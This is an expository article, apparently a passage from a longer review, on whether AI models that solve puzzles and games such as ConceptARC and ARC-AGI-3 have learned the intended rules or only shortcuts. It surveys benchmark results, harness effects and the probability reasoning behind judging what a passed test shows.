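### Right answers with unintended rules

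ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after the same change, and the solver has to make that change to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside", and their designers meant them to be easy for people.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solve the puzzles and state a rule with each answer. The researchers graded a rule as intended if it used the concept the designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. Like "A and C" for the lamp, an unintended rule agrees with everything the solver has seen.

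In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. A person and o3 both gave exactly that rule. The models received each grid as text, with a code from 0 to 9 for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by number, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. These three invented rows show how the two rules can agree on some inputs and give different answers on others.

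| Row of cells | What the model receives | Middle colour | Answer from Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, green, grey | 1 3 5 | Green | Green |
| Yellow, yellow, orange, yellow, yellow | 4 4 7 4 4 | Orange | Orange |
| Green, blue, grey | 3 1 5 | Blue | Green |

In the real puzzle, Claude's rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer. But the numbers that stand for the colours are arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could change the rule's answer for the same picture.

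In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in a related set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. The newer model GPT-5.2 solved 77% and 81% of the puzzles in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. The drop suggests that the model had come to depend on the digits, although a grid of punctuation marks may also be harder to read.

o3 solved 75.6% of the ConceptARC puzzles when it received them as text and could use a programming tool. People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, solved 73%. The rules that o3 and people gave with their correct answers differed more than their scores did.

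| Rule given with a right answer | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Missing or unclear | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers therefore came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of people's rules. Leaving those out raises the figure to 9%. If they were all unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the gap could be considerably smaller than it looks. People might also have taken shortcuts with the colour codes if they had received the puzzles as numbers, but nobody has tested this.

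The examples in a puzzle may support an unintended rule as well as they support the intended one, so an unintended rule is not necessarily a mistake. But o3 gave the right answer less often when it stated an unintended rule (76 of 137 puzzles, or 55%) than when it stated the intended one (264 of 275, or 96%). The new grid in each puzzle therefore works as a small transfer test, though it misses about half of o3's unintended rules.

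Testing with more new grids would not catch every unintended rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A shape with others on top of it often has less of its area showing, and this rule gave the right answer for all three test grids the designers had made for the puzzle.

### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

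A model might solve a puzzle one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated would produce the grid it gave. In the text version, the rule matched the grid for 98% of o3's answers, 95% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's.

This check cannot rule out a false description that gives the same result. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would have passed, because that method also gives 95.

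Wrong answers are more informative here, because a model that had used the intended rule and only described it badly should have got the puzzle right. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two, and its answer was wrong. o3 gave 61 wrong answers with unintended rules. Since only about 2% of its answers failed to match their rules, most of these 61 must have matched. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how o3 reached its answers, at least where the shortcut failed.

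These results are weaker evidence that a model has a consistent way of solving a particular puzzle. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, without the programming tool. The overall proportions stayed about the same, but a model's rule received the same grade all three times on only 54% to 56% of those puzzles. Grading also took judgement, and pairs of graders agreed on 85% of a sample of rules.

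All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers did not use the highest reasoning settings. The percentages may not hold for current models.

### The right rule with the wrong answer

When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of numbers, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of the rules they stated were still correct. This table covers all 480 puzzles, including those the models got wrong.

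| | Solved, text | Intended rule, text | Solved, pictures | Intended rule, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 58% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 192 of them but gave the right grid for only 98 of those. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or gave a colour the wrong number. About half of o3's answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's contained a visual error of this kind. Accuracy alone would therefore underestimate how often the models recognised the concept.

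On the text version, accuracy instead overstates how often o3 and Gemini stated the intended rule. Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it solved the puzzle. Some of its answers failed only because of their format, such as brackets around the rows, and accepting them would raise its accuracy to 59%.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied models that can explain a concept but misapply it. A model might correctly define a haiku, then write one with the wrong number of syllables. The researchers note that people and models often take the same exams. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand concepts in familiar ways, which a few well-chosen questions will expose. A model that misunderstands in ways no person would can answer those questions correctly without having the concept. The researchers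 call this "potemkin understanding" and report finding it in every model, task and subject area they examined.

The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They asked it to produce an example of a concept, then asked it whether that example fit the concept. A model with an unusual but consistent idea of the concept should accept its own example. The models often rejected theirs, and the researchers conclude that the models' ideas of the concepts were incoherent.

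A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, puts the overall failure rates at 20% to 28%. It accepts them as some evidence that models generalise badly, but objects that the study has no human comparison, and guesses that people would fail less often. The objection matters because people also state rules that they do not apply, as some did in the allergy task. Those people may have doubted that the rule covered the new foods, but such doubt cannot explain why a model rejects its own example. Still, researchers cannot tell how unusual the models' failures are without giving people the same questions.

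### How models look for a rule

A rule that a model states after answering does not show how it arrived at the answer. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) had models state a hypothesis before every test, in a version of Wason's number task that uses words. A model sees three items, such as "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and has to find the category the experimenters have in mind, in this case animals. It has 20 turns, and on each one it can either propose three more items and learn whether they all belong, or guess the category.

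All three starting items are vertebrates, so a model may well begin with "vertebrates" as its hypothesis. If it tests "dog, salmon, eagle", it will be told that they belong, whether the category is vertebrates or all animals. Testing "ant, crab, snail" will show that the hypothesis is too narrow. As in Wason's task, only a test outside the current hypothesis can reveal this mistake.

The researchers tested 12 models on 100 games. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% by finding the category, and it predicted a result that would confirm its hypothesis in only 27% of its tests. Models without extended reasoning did so in 66% to 82% of their tests, and the best of them won 41% of its games. Models that made more of these confirming tests won less often (a correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models). Extended reasoning did not help the smallest models. GPT-5-Nano won 12% of its games, fewer than any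 model without extended reasoning.

This does not mean that trying to disprove a hypothesis is always the better strategy. Bertolazzi and colleagues deliberately chose starting items from a narrow part of the category, which favours tests outside the hypothesis. To check this, they classified how each hypothesis related to the true category, and found that almost every model's hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the test turns. On the other turns, a confirming test could often have exposed the error too, as Klayman and Ha's analysis predicts.

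A model could also win after wrong guesses, so it did not have to recognise when it had enough evidence. If it guessed "vertebrates" and was told this was wrong, it could try a broader category next.

Some losing models proposed rules about the spelling of the words, such as that every item began with the letter "a". GPT-5.2-Chat did this at least once in 92% of the games it lost. But lost games are longer, which gives a model more chances to propose such a rule, so the spelling hypotheses may be as much a result of being stuck as a cause of losing.

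### Supplying the rule

A model that fails a task may not have found the rule, or it may have found the rule but been unable to use it. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by giving the model the rule and seeing how much it improves.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *WITNESS* with puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and the player learns about them by submitting paths and seeing which cells broke a rule. The models receive the grid as text, so they don't have to interpret a picture.

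The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people who did not know the rules either:

score for a solved level = (people's actions ÷ model's actions)²

An unsolved level scores zero and ends the game. The fifth level counts five times as much as the first, and the maximum total score is 100. A model that took twice as many actions as people on every level would score 25. A model that matched people on the first four levels and failed the fifth would score 67, because (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15 = 0.67.

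A prompt with the rules is longer than one without them, and the extra text might help for other reasons, so the researchers wrote a control text of the same length. Both texts explained which action moved the path in which direction, which players normally have to discover. The control then gave general advice, such as testing one thing at a time and deleting any rule that an observation contradicts, but no rules of the game. The researchers measured the benefit of the rules as the difference between the two conditions. Each model played eight games five times.

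| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rules | Games completed out of 40, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 30, 34, 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 25, 30, 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 5, 6, 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training on other games | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 7, 8, 31 |

Ning and colleagues conclude that finding the rules is a major difficulty for Opus 5. Having to find them did lower its score, but it already completed 34 of the 40 games with only general advice. Much of its gain from being given the rules came from using fewer actions, as expected, since a model that knows the rules does not need to experiment. Finding the rules took Opus 5 many actions but usually did not stop it from finishing these five levels.

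Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored only one point more with the rules than with general advice, and it completed no more games. After practice on 22 other games, however, the same model gained more than 27 points from the rules. A model therefore seems able to learn how to use a rule it is given. The comparison is imperfect, because half of the eight games combined rules from the training games in new ways.

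The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning and limited the length of their replies. When the trained version of Qwen had the rules, 57% of its replies reached this limit before it had chosen any actions. With a higher limit, it might have done even better, and the untrained version might have benefited too.

Other researchers have found that stronger models do much better when given the rule. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games with hidden rules, such as that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without the rules and 69 when given descriptions of them, which contained no advice on strategy. When it had the descriptions, Gemini almost stopped using the practice area, where players can experiment freely.

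Battleday and colleagues had no control text, but the rise is far larger than the one to five points that general advice added on the path puzzles. However, their descriptions included the conditions for winning, which players otherwise have to discover. The descriptions therefore gave Gemini the goal of the game as well as its workings, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

In Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Visual Cipher Bench*, the puzzles are line drawings without instructions. The control was a hint about how to describe the puzzle, without its rule. In one puzzle, for example, the control hint explained that the pictured objects form pairs and that each pair yields two words for a grid. The hint with the rule added that the two names swap their opening sounds. (A pear and a bat would give "bear" and "pat".)

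Three models each attempted ten puzzles three times in each condition. They solved 12% with no hint, 17% with the control hint and 51% with the rule. The rule helped much more with some types of puzzle than with others.

| Type of puzzle | No hint | Control hint | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule from examples | 0% | 4% | 85% |
| Spatial, such as folding or rotating | 39% | 44% | 61% |
| Outside knowledge, such as wordplay | 17% | 11% | 33% |
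| Logic | 4% | 15% | 22% |

For the first type, finding the rule was clearly the main obstacle. This result comes from only three puzzles, though, and their hints were almost complete procedures. One hint gave the direction to rotate a pattern and how far to shift its rows and columns. The logic puzzles stayed hard even with the rule because they require long searches. The weakest of the three models, GPT-6 Luna, solved 17% of all the puzzles when given the rule, while the other two solved about 70%.

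Hong and colleagues also read some of the failed attempts. Most often, the agent had found a rule that fit some of the examples and had not checked it against the rest. Successful agents wrote down several possible rules and tested each against every example.

### Knowing the rule and failing to carry it out

A model may not understand a rule it is given. Qwen3.8-27B may have misunderstood the rules it was given for the path puzzles, or it may have understood them but been unable to plan a path.

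*ICLWorld* checks whether an agent knows the rule by asking it a multiple-choice question before it acts. Its computer and robot tasks come with three alternative rules, each requiring different actions to reach the same goal. One task is to tidy the titles in a music library, and the rule may be to write each title in capitals, in lower case, or with only its last letter capitalized. The agent receives the rule as text or watches a video of someone applying it. It then answers the question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the answer cannot influence its actions.

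After watching the videos, GPT-6 Astra answered 97% of the questions about computer tasks correctly and succeeded in 58% of the tasks. For the robot tasks, it answered 50 of 51 questions correctly and succeeded in 10 tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, answered every robot question correctly and succeeded in 3 of 51 tasks. The three models tested this way identified the rule but failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases. They rarely succeeded after a wrong answer.

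Choosing a rule from a list is easier than stating it, so these scores may overstate what the agents had learned from the videos. The weaker models relied partly on copying. *ICLWorld* tested six models. In 13 computer tasks, the four weaker ones succeeded 85% of the time when the situation matched the video exactly, but 46% of the time when the details changed and the rule did not. When they had written rules instead of videos, changing the details hardly affected their success. The two strongest models stayed above 85% with the videos even when the details changed.

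Many of the robot failures had little to do with the rule. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to load four coloured blocks into a box in a particular order. It identified the order and started with the right block, but the block did not settle into its place. The model tried several times to pick it up again, then gave up. It was controlling two robot arms with on-screen buttons and judging distances from camera pictures. Its failure was closer to poor execution than to misunderstanding a concept.

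The computer tasks are a better test of using a rule because they need no such dexterity. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76% of these tasks under the easiest rule, but in only 38% under all three rules. Rules that went against an agent's usual behaviour were harder to follow. In the number-sliding game 2048, models did much better when the rule was to maximise the score than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner. But the harder computer tasks are long procedures across several applications, so some of these failures may also have come from steps unrelated to the rule.

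### Whether this is a double dissociation

A language model would show the equivalent of Berry and Broadbent's double dissociation if one change made it succeed more often without learning more rules, and another gave it the rule without making it succeed more often.

ConceptARC comes close to the first. With the text version and no programming tool, more reasoning raised the number of puzzles o3 solved from 328 to 370 out of 480, but the number for which it stated the intended rule rose only from 257 to 262. Of the 42 additional right answers, 26 came with unintended or incorrect rules. The other 16 reflect fewer mistakes in applying the intended rule. The path puzzles come close to the second, since giving Qwen3.8-27B the rules barely improved its results.

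These two findings do not make a strict double dissociation, because they come from different models and different puzzles. Beger and colleagues also ran o3 only once at each setting on the full set, and Ning and colleagues did not check whether Qwen had understood the rules. The robot tasks do include such a check, but controlling a robot is so much harder than answering a multiple-choice question that difficulty alone could explain the gap.

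The strongest evidence that solving a puzzle and stating its rule are partly separate abilities comes from ConceptARC. With text, o3 solved more puzzles than it stated intended rules for, and with pictures it did the opposite. If one task were simply harder than the other, the order should have stayed the same. Pictures interfere more with reading and reproducing a grid than with recognising a concept, while the numbers in the text version allow shortcuts that lead to right answers.

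The abilities are related, however. Instruction did not help people control the sugar factory unless they also talked through their decisions, but giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules alone raised its wins from 18 to 69. Strong models can usually succeed when given a written rule if the task is in text and needs no long search. They can also succeed without the intended rule, so their success is much weaker evidence that they have it.

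## Recorded play in games with unstated rules

A model that solves a single puzzle with an unintended rule may never need that rule again. In a game with several levels, a rule that worked on one level may fail on the next. Researchers with a recording of the model's moves and stated reasoning can look for the moment when the rule fails.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released 135 games of this kind in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

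Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that a player who acts at random will sometimes clear it. Later levels keep the earlier mechanics and add new ones. In the game ls20, for example, the player must reach a goal that opens only when a key in the corner of the screen matches it in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on certain tiles changes the key. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) lists what each level adds and the number of actions in the human baseline.

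| Level of ls20 | What is new | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A key, a goal and a tile that turns the key | 22 |
| 2 | The key needs three turns, and moves use up a limited supply twice as fast | 123 |
| 3 | A tile changes the key's colour, and two strips throw the player to the next wall | 73 |
| 4 | A tile changes the key's shape | 84 |
| 5 | One of the tiles moves with every action | 96 |
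| 6 | There are two goals, and all three kinds of tile move | 192 |
| 7 | Fog hides everything more than 20 cells away | 186 |

Scoring works as in WITNESS, with each level's score the square of the human baseline divided by the player's actions, and later levels counting for more. The weights for seven levels run from 1 to 7 and add up to 28. Suppose an agent clears level 1 in 44 actions, level 2 in 123 and level 3 in 146, and then fails. Its level scores are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, and its score for the game is

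(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 28 = 10.7%

An agent that matched the baseline on level 1 and failed level 2 would score only 3.6%, so an agent with a very low score may still have cleared a level. Every experiment in the game counts as an action and lowers the score, but thinking does not.

### How often people fail

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games by members of the public in San Francisco, who finished the game in 145 of those attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished, so they lost only $5 by giving up on a hard game.

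The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a score of 100% means playing as efficiently as a typical successful person. Most attempts were not successful.

### A level cleared with the wrong theory

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC Prize Foundation's hidden games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing its public games. They wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

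In ka59, Opus cleared level 1 in 37 actions. Opus's theory was that a click teleported the character it controlled, which was wrong but didn't matter on that level. ARC Prize mentions that the player can switch to a second character, which might look like teleporting. Level 2 required pushing things and matching shapes, but Opus's theory became "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered.

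The mistake can't be seen in the score. Opus got 2.04% for the game, out of a possible 3.6% or so for level 1. That corresponds to about three quarters of the human baseline's efficiency, which is a respectable result.

ARC Prize calls this "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game" and gives one other example, which fits less well because Opus had the right rule for the level it cleared. In ar25, Opus worked out by its fourth step that objects move in mirror image, and cleared level 1. On level 2, it discovered after more than 200 steps that the mirror line can also move, but it didn't hold on to this rule and turned to imaginary ones about punching holes.

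The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In another game, cd82, Opus identified early that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should point the container the right way before pouring. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, right or wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including the right ones, but did not commit to them.

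Ten people tried ka59. Seven cleared level 1, and two of those seven stopped there, as Opus did. The recordings don't show what the two were thinking, so they may have had the same problem as Opus or may have lost interest.

### Turning the key a second time

Aioanei and colleagues used the game ls20 to study what players do when they could already win. On level 1, the key needs one turn to match the goal. When the player steps on the turning tile, the key turns and white frames appear to show the match.

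In 9 of 18 recordings of people who finished the game, the player had a matching key but turned it again before entering the goal. In eight of the nine, the player did so at the first opportunity, by stepping off the tile and straight back on. Because the key has four orientations, restoring the match took three more turns. The detour took extra actions, but it let the player see again what the tile does.

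The researchers compared this with a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model. In one play, the model detected the flash but inferred that it had collected the tile, which looks like a white plus. It then reached the goal in seven moves. This could not show whether the model had collected the plus or turned the key, because the goal would open either way. The model later corrected itself, writing that "the plus was NEVER collected".

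Aioanei and colleagues use the term "momentum" for when a player keeps investigating something unexplained although the goal is already within reach, and they suggest that a drive to understand may explain it in people. The comparison between people and the model is too small to establish a difference. The model turned the key again in one of four plays, and half the people also went straight to the goal. It is also not known whether the people who turned the key again learned more from it.

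The contrast is clearer in level 3. In four other plays, the model mentioned the new tile that changes the key's colour, and once called it a "color wheel". In three of them, it still walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings that the researchers examined in detail, the player stepped on the colour tile before the turning tile.

Other research suggests that people and models are more alike. *From Interaction to Abstraction* compared several types of AI system with people who learned games in a brain scanner. A large reasoning model came closest to how people behaved while discovering the games. Its internal activity also predicted activity in the relevant brain regions about ten times better than the reinforcement learning systems did.

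### Whether the same player would fail again

A recording of a failure shows one attempt, and the same model might do better on another. To measure this, Aioanei and colleagues chose four moments from plays in which the model had used 82,000 to 127,000 tokens on a level and failed. They restored the game and the model's conversation to each moment and let the model continue ten times from there. It cleared the level without help in 19 of the 40 continuations.

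A remedy tried once at such a moment would therefore seem to work about half the time, even if it did nothing. The result also limits what the ka59 recording can show. Opus kept a wrong theory after a win, and the theory then led to a failure, but Opus might have recovered in another attempt from the same position.

In a game called vc33, a bar turned orange and back to grey between two of the screens the model saw. One remedy, a note about the orange colour, raised completions at one moment from 9 of 20 without help to 17 of 20. Similar notes made no difference at moments from three other games, with 14 of 30 completions either way.

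The researchers also tried to make the model check its rules more often. They trained it on 736 of its own replies, which it had rewritten to include checks, and then had the original and trained models play the same 30 new games.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies stating a rule in code that also checked it against the record | 18% | 82% |
| Typical length of a reply, in tokens | 378 | 1,370 |
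| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |
| Games won | 22 | 7 |

The model checked more but did not play better. This does not show that the checks themselves made its play worse, because the training also changed other behaviour, and longer replies use up limited time. Every training example contained a check, so the model could not learn when a check was worth making.

A check is also useless if it would give the same result whether or not the rule is true. In one play of cd82, the model defended its table of rules for pouring paint by writing "These were validated by level 3's completion". The table included a rule for pouring to the left, but the winning plan on level 3 included no leftward pour.

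It is hard to measure how often models test their rules properly. AI readers judged 32 failed plays twice, using the same instructions, and found a proper test in 8 of the plays in one reading and 21 in the other. ARC Prize's analysis also relied on AI readers, although people checked its findings.

### Opening a second lock

The levels of a game share both appearance and rules. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and models can carry a rule over when appearances change, using a task from a 2018 study of people. Seven levers control a door, and three combinations of two levers open it. The player has 30 attempts to find all three. In some rooms the combinations share their first lever, and in others they share their second.

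When models received a single room as text, they did as well as people or better. People found all three combinations 65% of the time and needed 20.7 attempts on average, while Gemini 3 Flash always found them and needed 9.1. The next test measured performance after experience of another room with the same structure but different lever positions.

| Average attempts | People | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
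|---|---|---|---|
| All three combinations, no earlier room | 20.7 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| All three combinations, after an earlier room | 13.9 | 7.3 | 17.4 |

People found the first combination faster, in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. None of the four models found it reliably faster. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.2 found the second combination faster, with Gemini taking 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no reliable improvement on either combination.

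Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply an abstract structure immediately, whereas models must first connect it to the new room. But the people had played in the earlier room themselves, and the models had only read a list of its solutions. Knowing how the combinations are related should also help mainly after the player has found one, since it gives little indication of which levers to try first. Gemini's results are about what one would expect from a player who understood the structure, and people's faster start may come partly from practice with the task. GPT-5.2's results are better evidence of a failure to transfer, because it had three solutions with the same structure and seems not to have used them.

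### From under 1% to 100%

When the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best model scored 0.5%. The foundation's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* record how quickly the top score changed on the hidden games it uses for such tests.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
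| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The harness is the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the AI company's own memory management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. By default, models cannot run code in either harness.

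The jump from 7.8% to 99.9% therefore comes from both a better model and a better memory, and memory alone accounts for much of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the Standard harness. In some of the Standard harness failures, the model had probably found a rule and then lost it. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter seems the fairer comparison with them.

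It could still be unfair if someone had built the harness for these games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

In December, the foundation announced the results of its yearly competition. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning ARC-AGI-3 entry, which can run offline, scored 72.56%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% depended on a provider adapter.

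GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it kept notes in its own shorthand on the state of the game and what each control did, and describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs such models, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

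### Rules written as programs

An agent can also write its theory of a game as a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. A computer can then check the program's predictions against every move so far.

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness around this idea. The agent writes a program, and the harness replays the recorded moves through it and reports every wrong prediction. The agent can then search for a plan inside the program without using any actions in the game. When it carries out the plan, the harness stops it at the first move that does not go as predicted. On level 3 of ls20, for instance, an agent whose program lacks the colour tile will predict that the key stays orange, see it turn blue, and have to revise the program.

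With Claude Fable 5, this raised the score on the public games to 99.2%, from 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding software. The agent finished all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the harness and tested a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten longest games.

| Version of the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
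| Theory in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Without the replay, an agent playing ar25 revised its theory to fit the current level and made it less accurate for earlier ones. The share of past moves that the theory predicted correctly fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Without the planning tools, an agent reached level 5 of ls20 with a program that passed all 252 checks, but it took 233 actions to clear the level, compared with 65 for the complete version. Like the agents that could state a puzzle's rules but not solve it, this one described single moves well but had trouble combining them.

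A replay would probably have exposed the error in Opus 4.7's theory that a click in ka59 teleports the character. If a click only switches characters, the old character stays where it was, so a program that predicted teleporting would have got the next screen wrong. A replay would not have exposed any error in the untested rule for pouring left in cd82, because no left pour on level 3 could have contradicted it.

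Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, went further and tested an agent's rules on moves the agent had never seen. The agent first collects small hypotheses, each with a program to check it, and cannot continue playing while any of them contradicts the record. It then merges the hypotheses into fewer, more general rules. In the game lp85, it replaced eleven hypotheses about four types of button with the single rule that every button rearranges the tiles.

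In ls20, the original hypotheses passed every check against the record but were right on only 67% to 70% of valid moves from screens the agent had not seen. The merged rules were right on more than 99%. In two other games, the merged rules accepted every valid new move. When the researchers secretly changed what a click did in one of these games, the rules rejected all 4,031 resulting moves. At least for the three games tested, these results are much better evidence than a win that the agent had learned how the game works.

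The agent also translated its rules into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tried to prove that certain levels were impossible. The researchers had altered two levels so that the player always ran out of supplies just before winning. In all six runs, the agent produced a valid proof that its version of the game could not be won within the limit. But in two runs it overestimated the supplies needed to win because its rules were stricter than the real ones. In one of these, it had not discovered that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it. After the researchers told the agent only that winning took fewer supplies than it had estimated, it went back to the game, found the faulty rules and corrected both estimates.

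With Claude Opus 5, this system finished all 25 public games and scored 99.9. Pan and colleagues report that its winning runs used 43% as many actions as the human baseline. But in 22 games, the run they counted came after earlier practice, while the baseline comes from people playing for the first time. Including exploration, the agent took 24,604 actions, about 1.4 times the baseline.

### What a score leaves open

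In ARC Prize's games, the strongest systems now largely avoid the failure that the foundation described in spring. They clear the later levels, which require combining earlier mechanics in new ways. This is much better evidence that they have learned the rules than Opus 4.7's win on level 1 of ka59. But even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a system has learned them, since the foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Replaying moves doesn't work on hidden games, but a player that solves a hidden game efficiently still sees little of what other moves would have done, because it stops exploring once it succeeds.

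A score also cannot show how much of an agent's success came from learning during the test. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate that learning with 20 text games whose rules contradict ordinary expectations. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. Agents play each game five or ten times and can use what they remember from earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0), but Qwen 3.8 Max, which averaged 51.1, improved slightly more between its early and late attempts (25.2 points against 23.0).

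Success sometimes stopped agents from learning more. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, an Opus 5 agent failed several times to make more valuable gems, decided they were impossible, and kept repeating recipes it knew. The best human player in each game reached a higher peak on average than any of the models in the main comparison (84.3 against 80.1). This comparison favors people because it uses the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, while each agent had three trials. People varied their actions more than the agents did from one attempt to the next.

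In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions in which nothing changes. When nothing changed, Claude Sonnet 5 improved faster than Opus 5, by 4.9 points per attempt against 4.1. When these details changed, Sonnet's rate fell to 2.2 and Opus's to 3.5. Opus applied a rule it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. Some of the agents that transferred poorly had remembered the position of a good choice on the menu and chose that position again after the menu changed.

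## What a test must show before a machine counts as having generalised

An agent that remembers positions on a menu will keep winning as long as the menu stays the same. Winning is evidence that an agent has learned the rule only to the extent that agents without the rule tend to lose.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a machine is equally likely to have learned the rule or a shortcut, and it passes a test that 95% of rule learners and 90% of shortcut learners pass. The probability that it has the rule is then

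0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

so the tester knows hardly more than before. If 90% of rule learners and 10% of shortcut learners pass the test, a pass raises the probability to

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%

The second test is much better because most shortcut learners fail it, even though fewer rule learners pass. How much a pass tells us also depends on how many machines have the rule to begin with. If only one in ten does, passing the second test raises the probability that a machine has the rule to just 50%. (These figures are invented.)

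Repeating a weak test rarely gives independent results, because a shortcut that works on one ordinary case usually works on the next. If the results were independent, 41 passes on the first test would also raise the probability to 90%.

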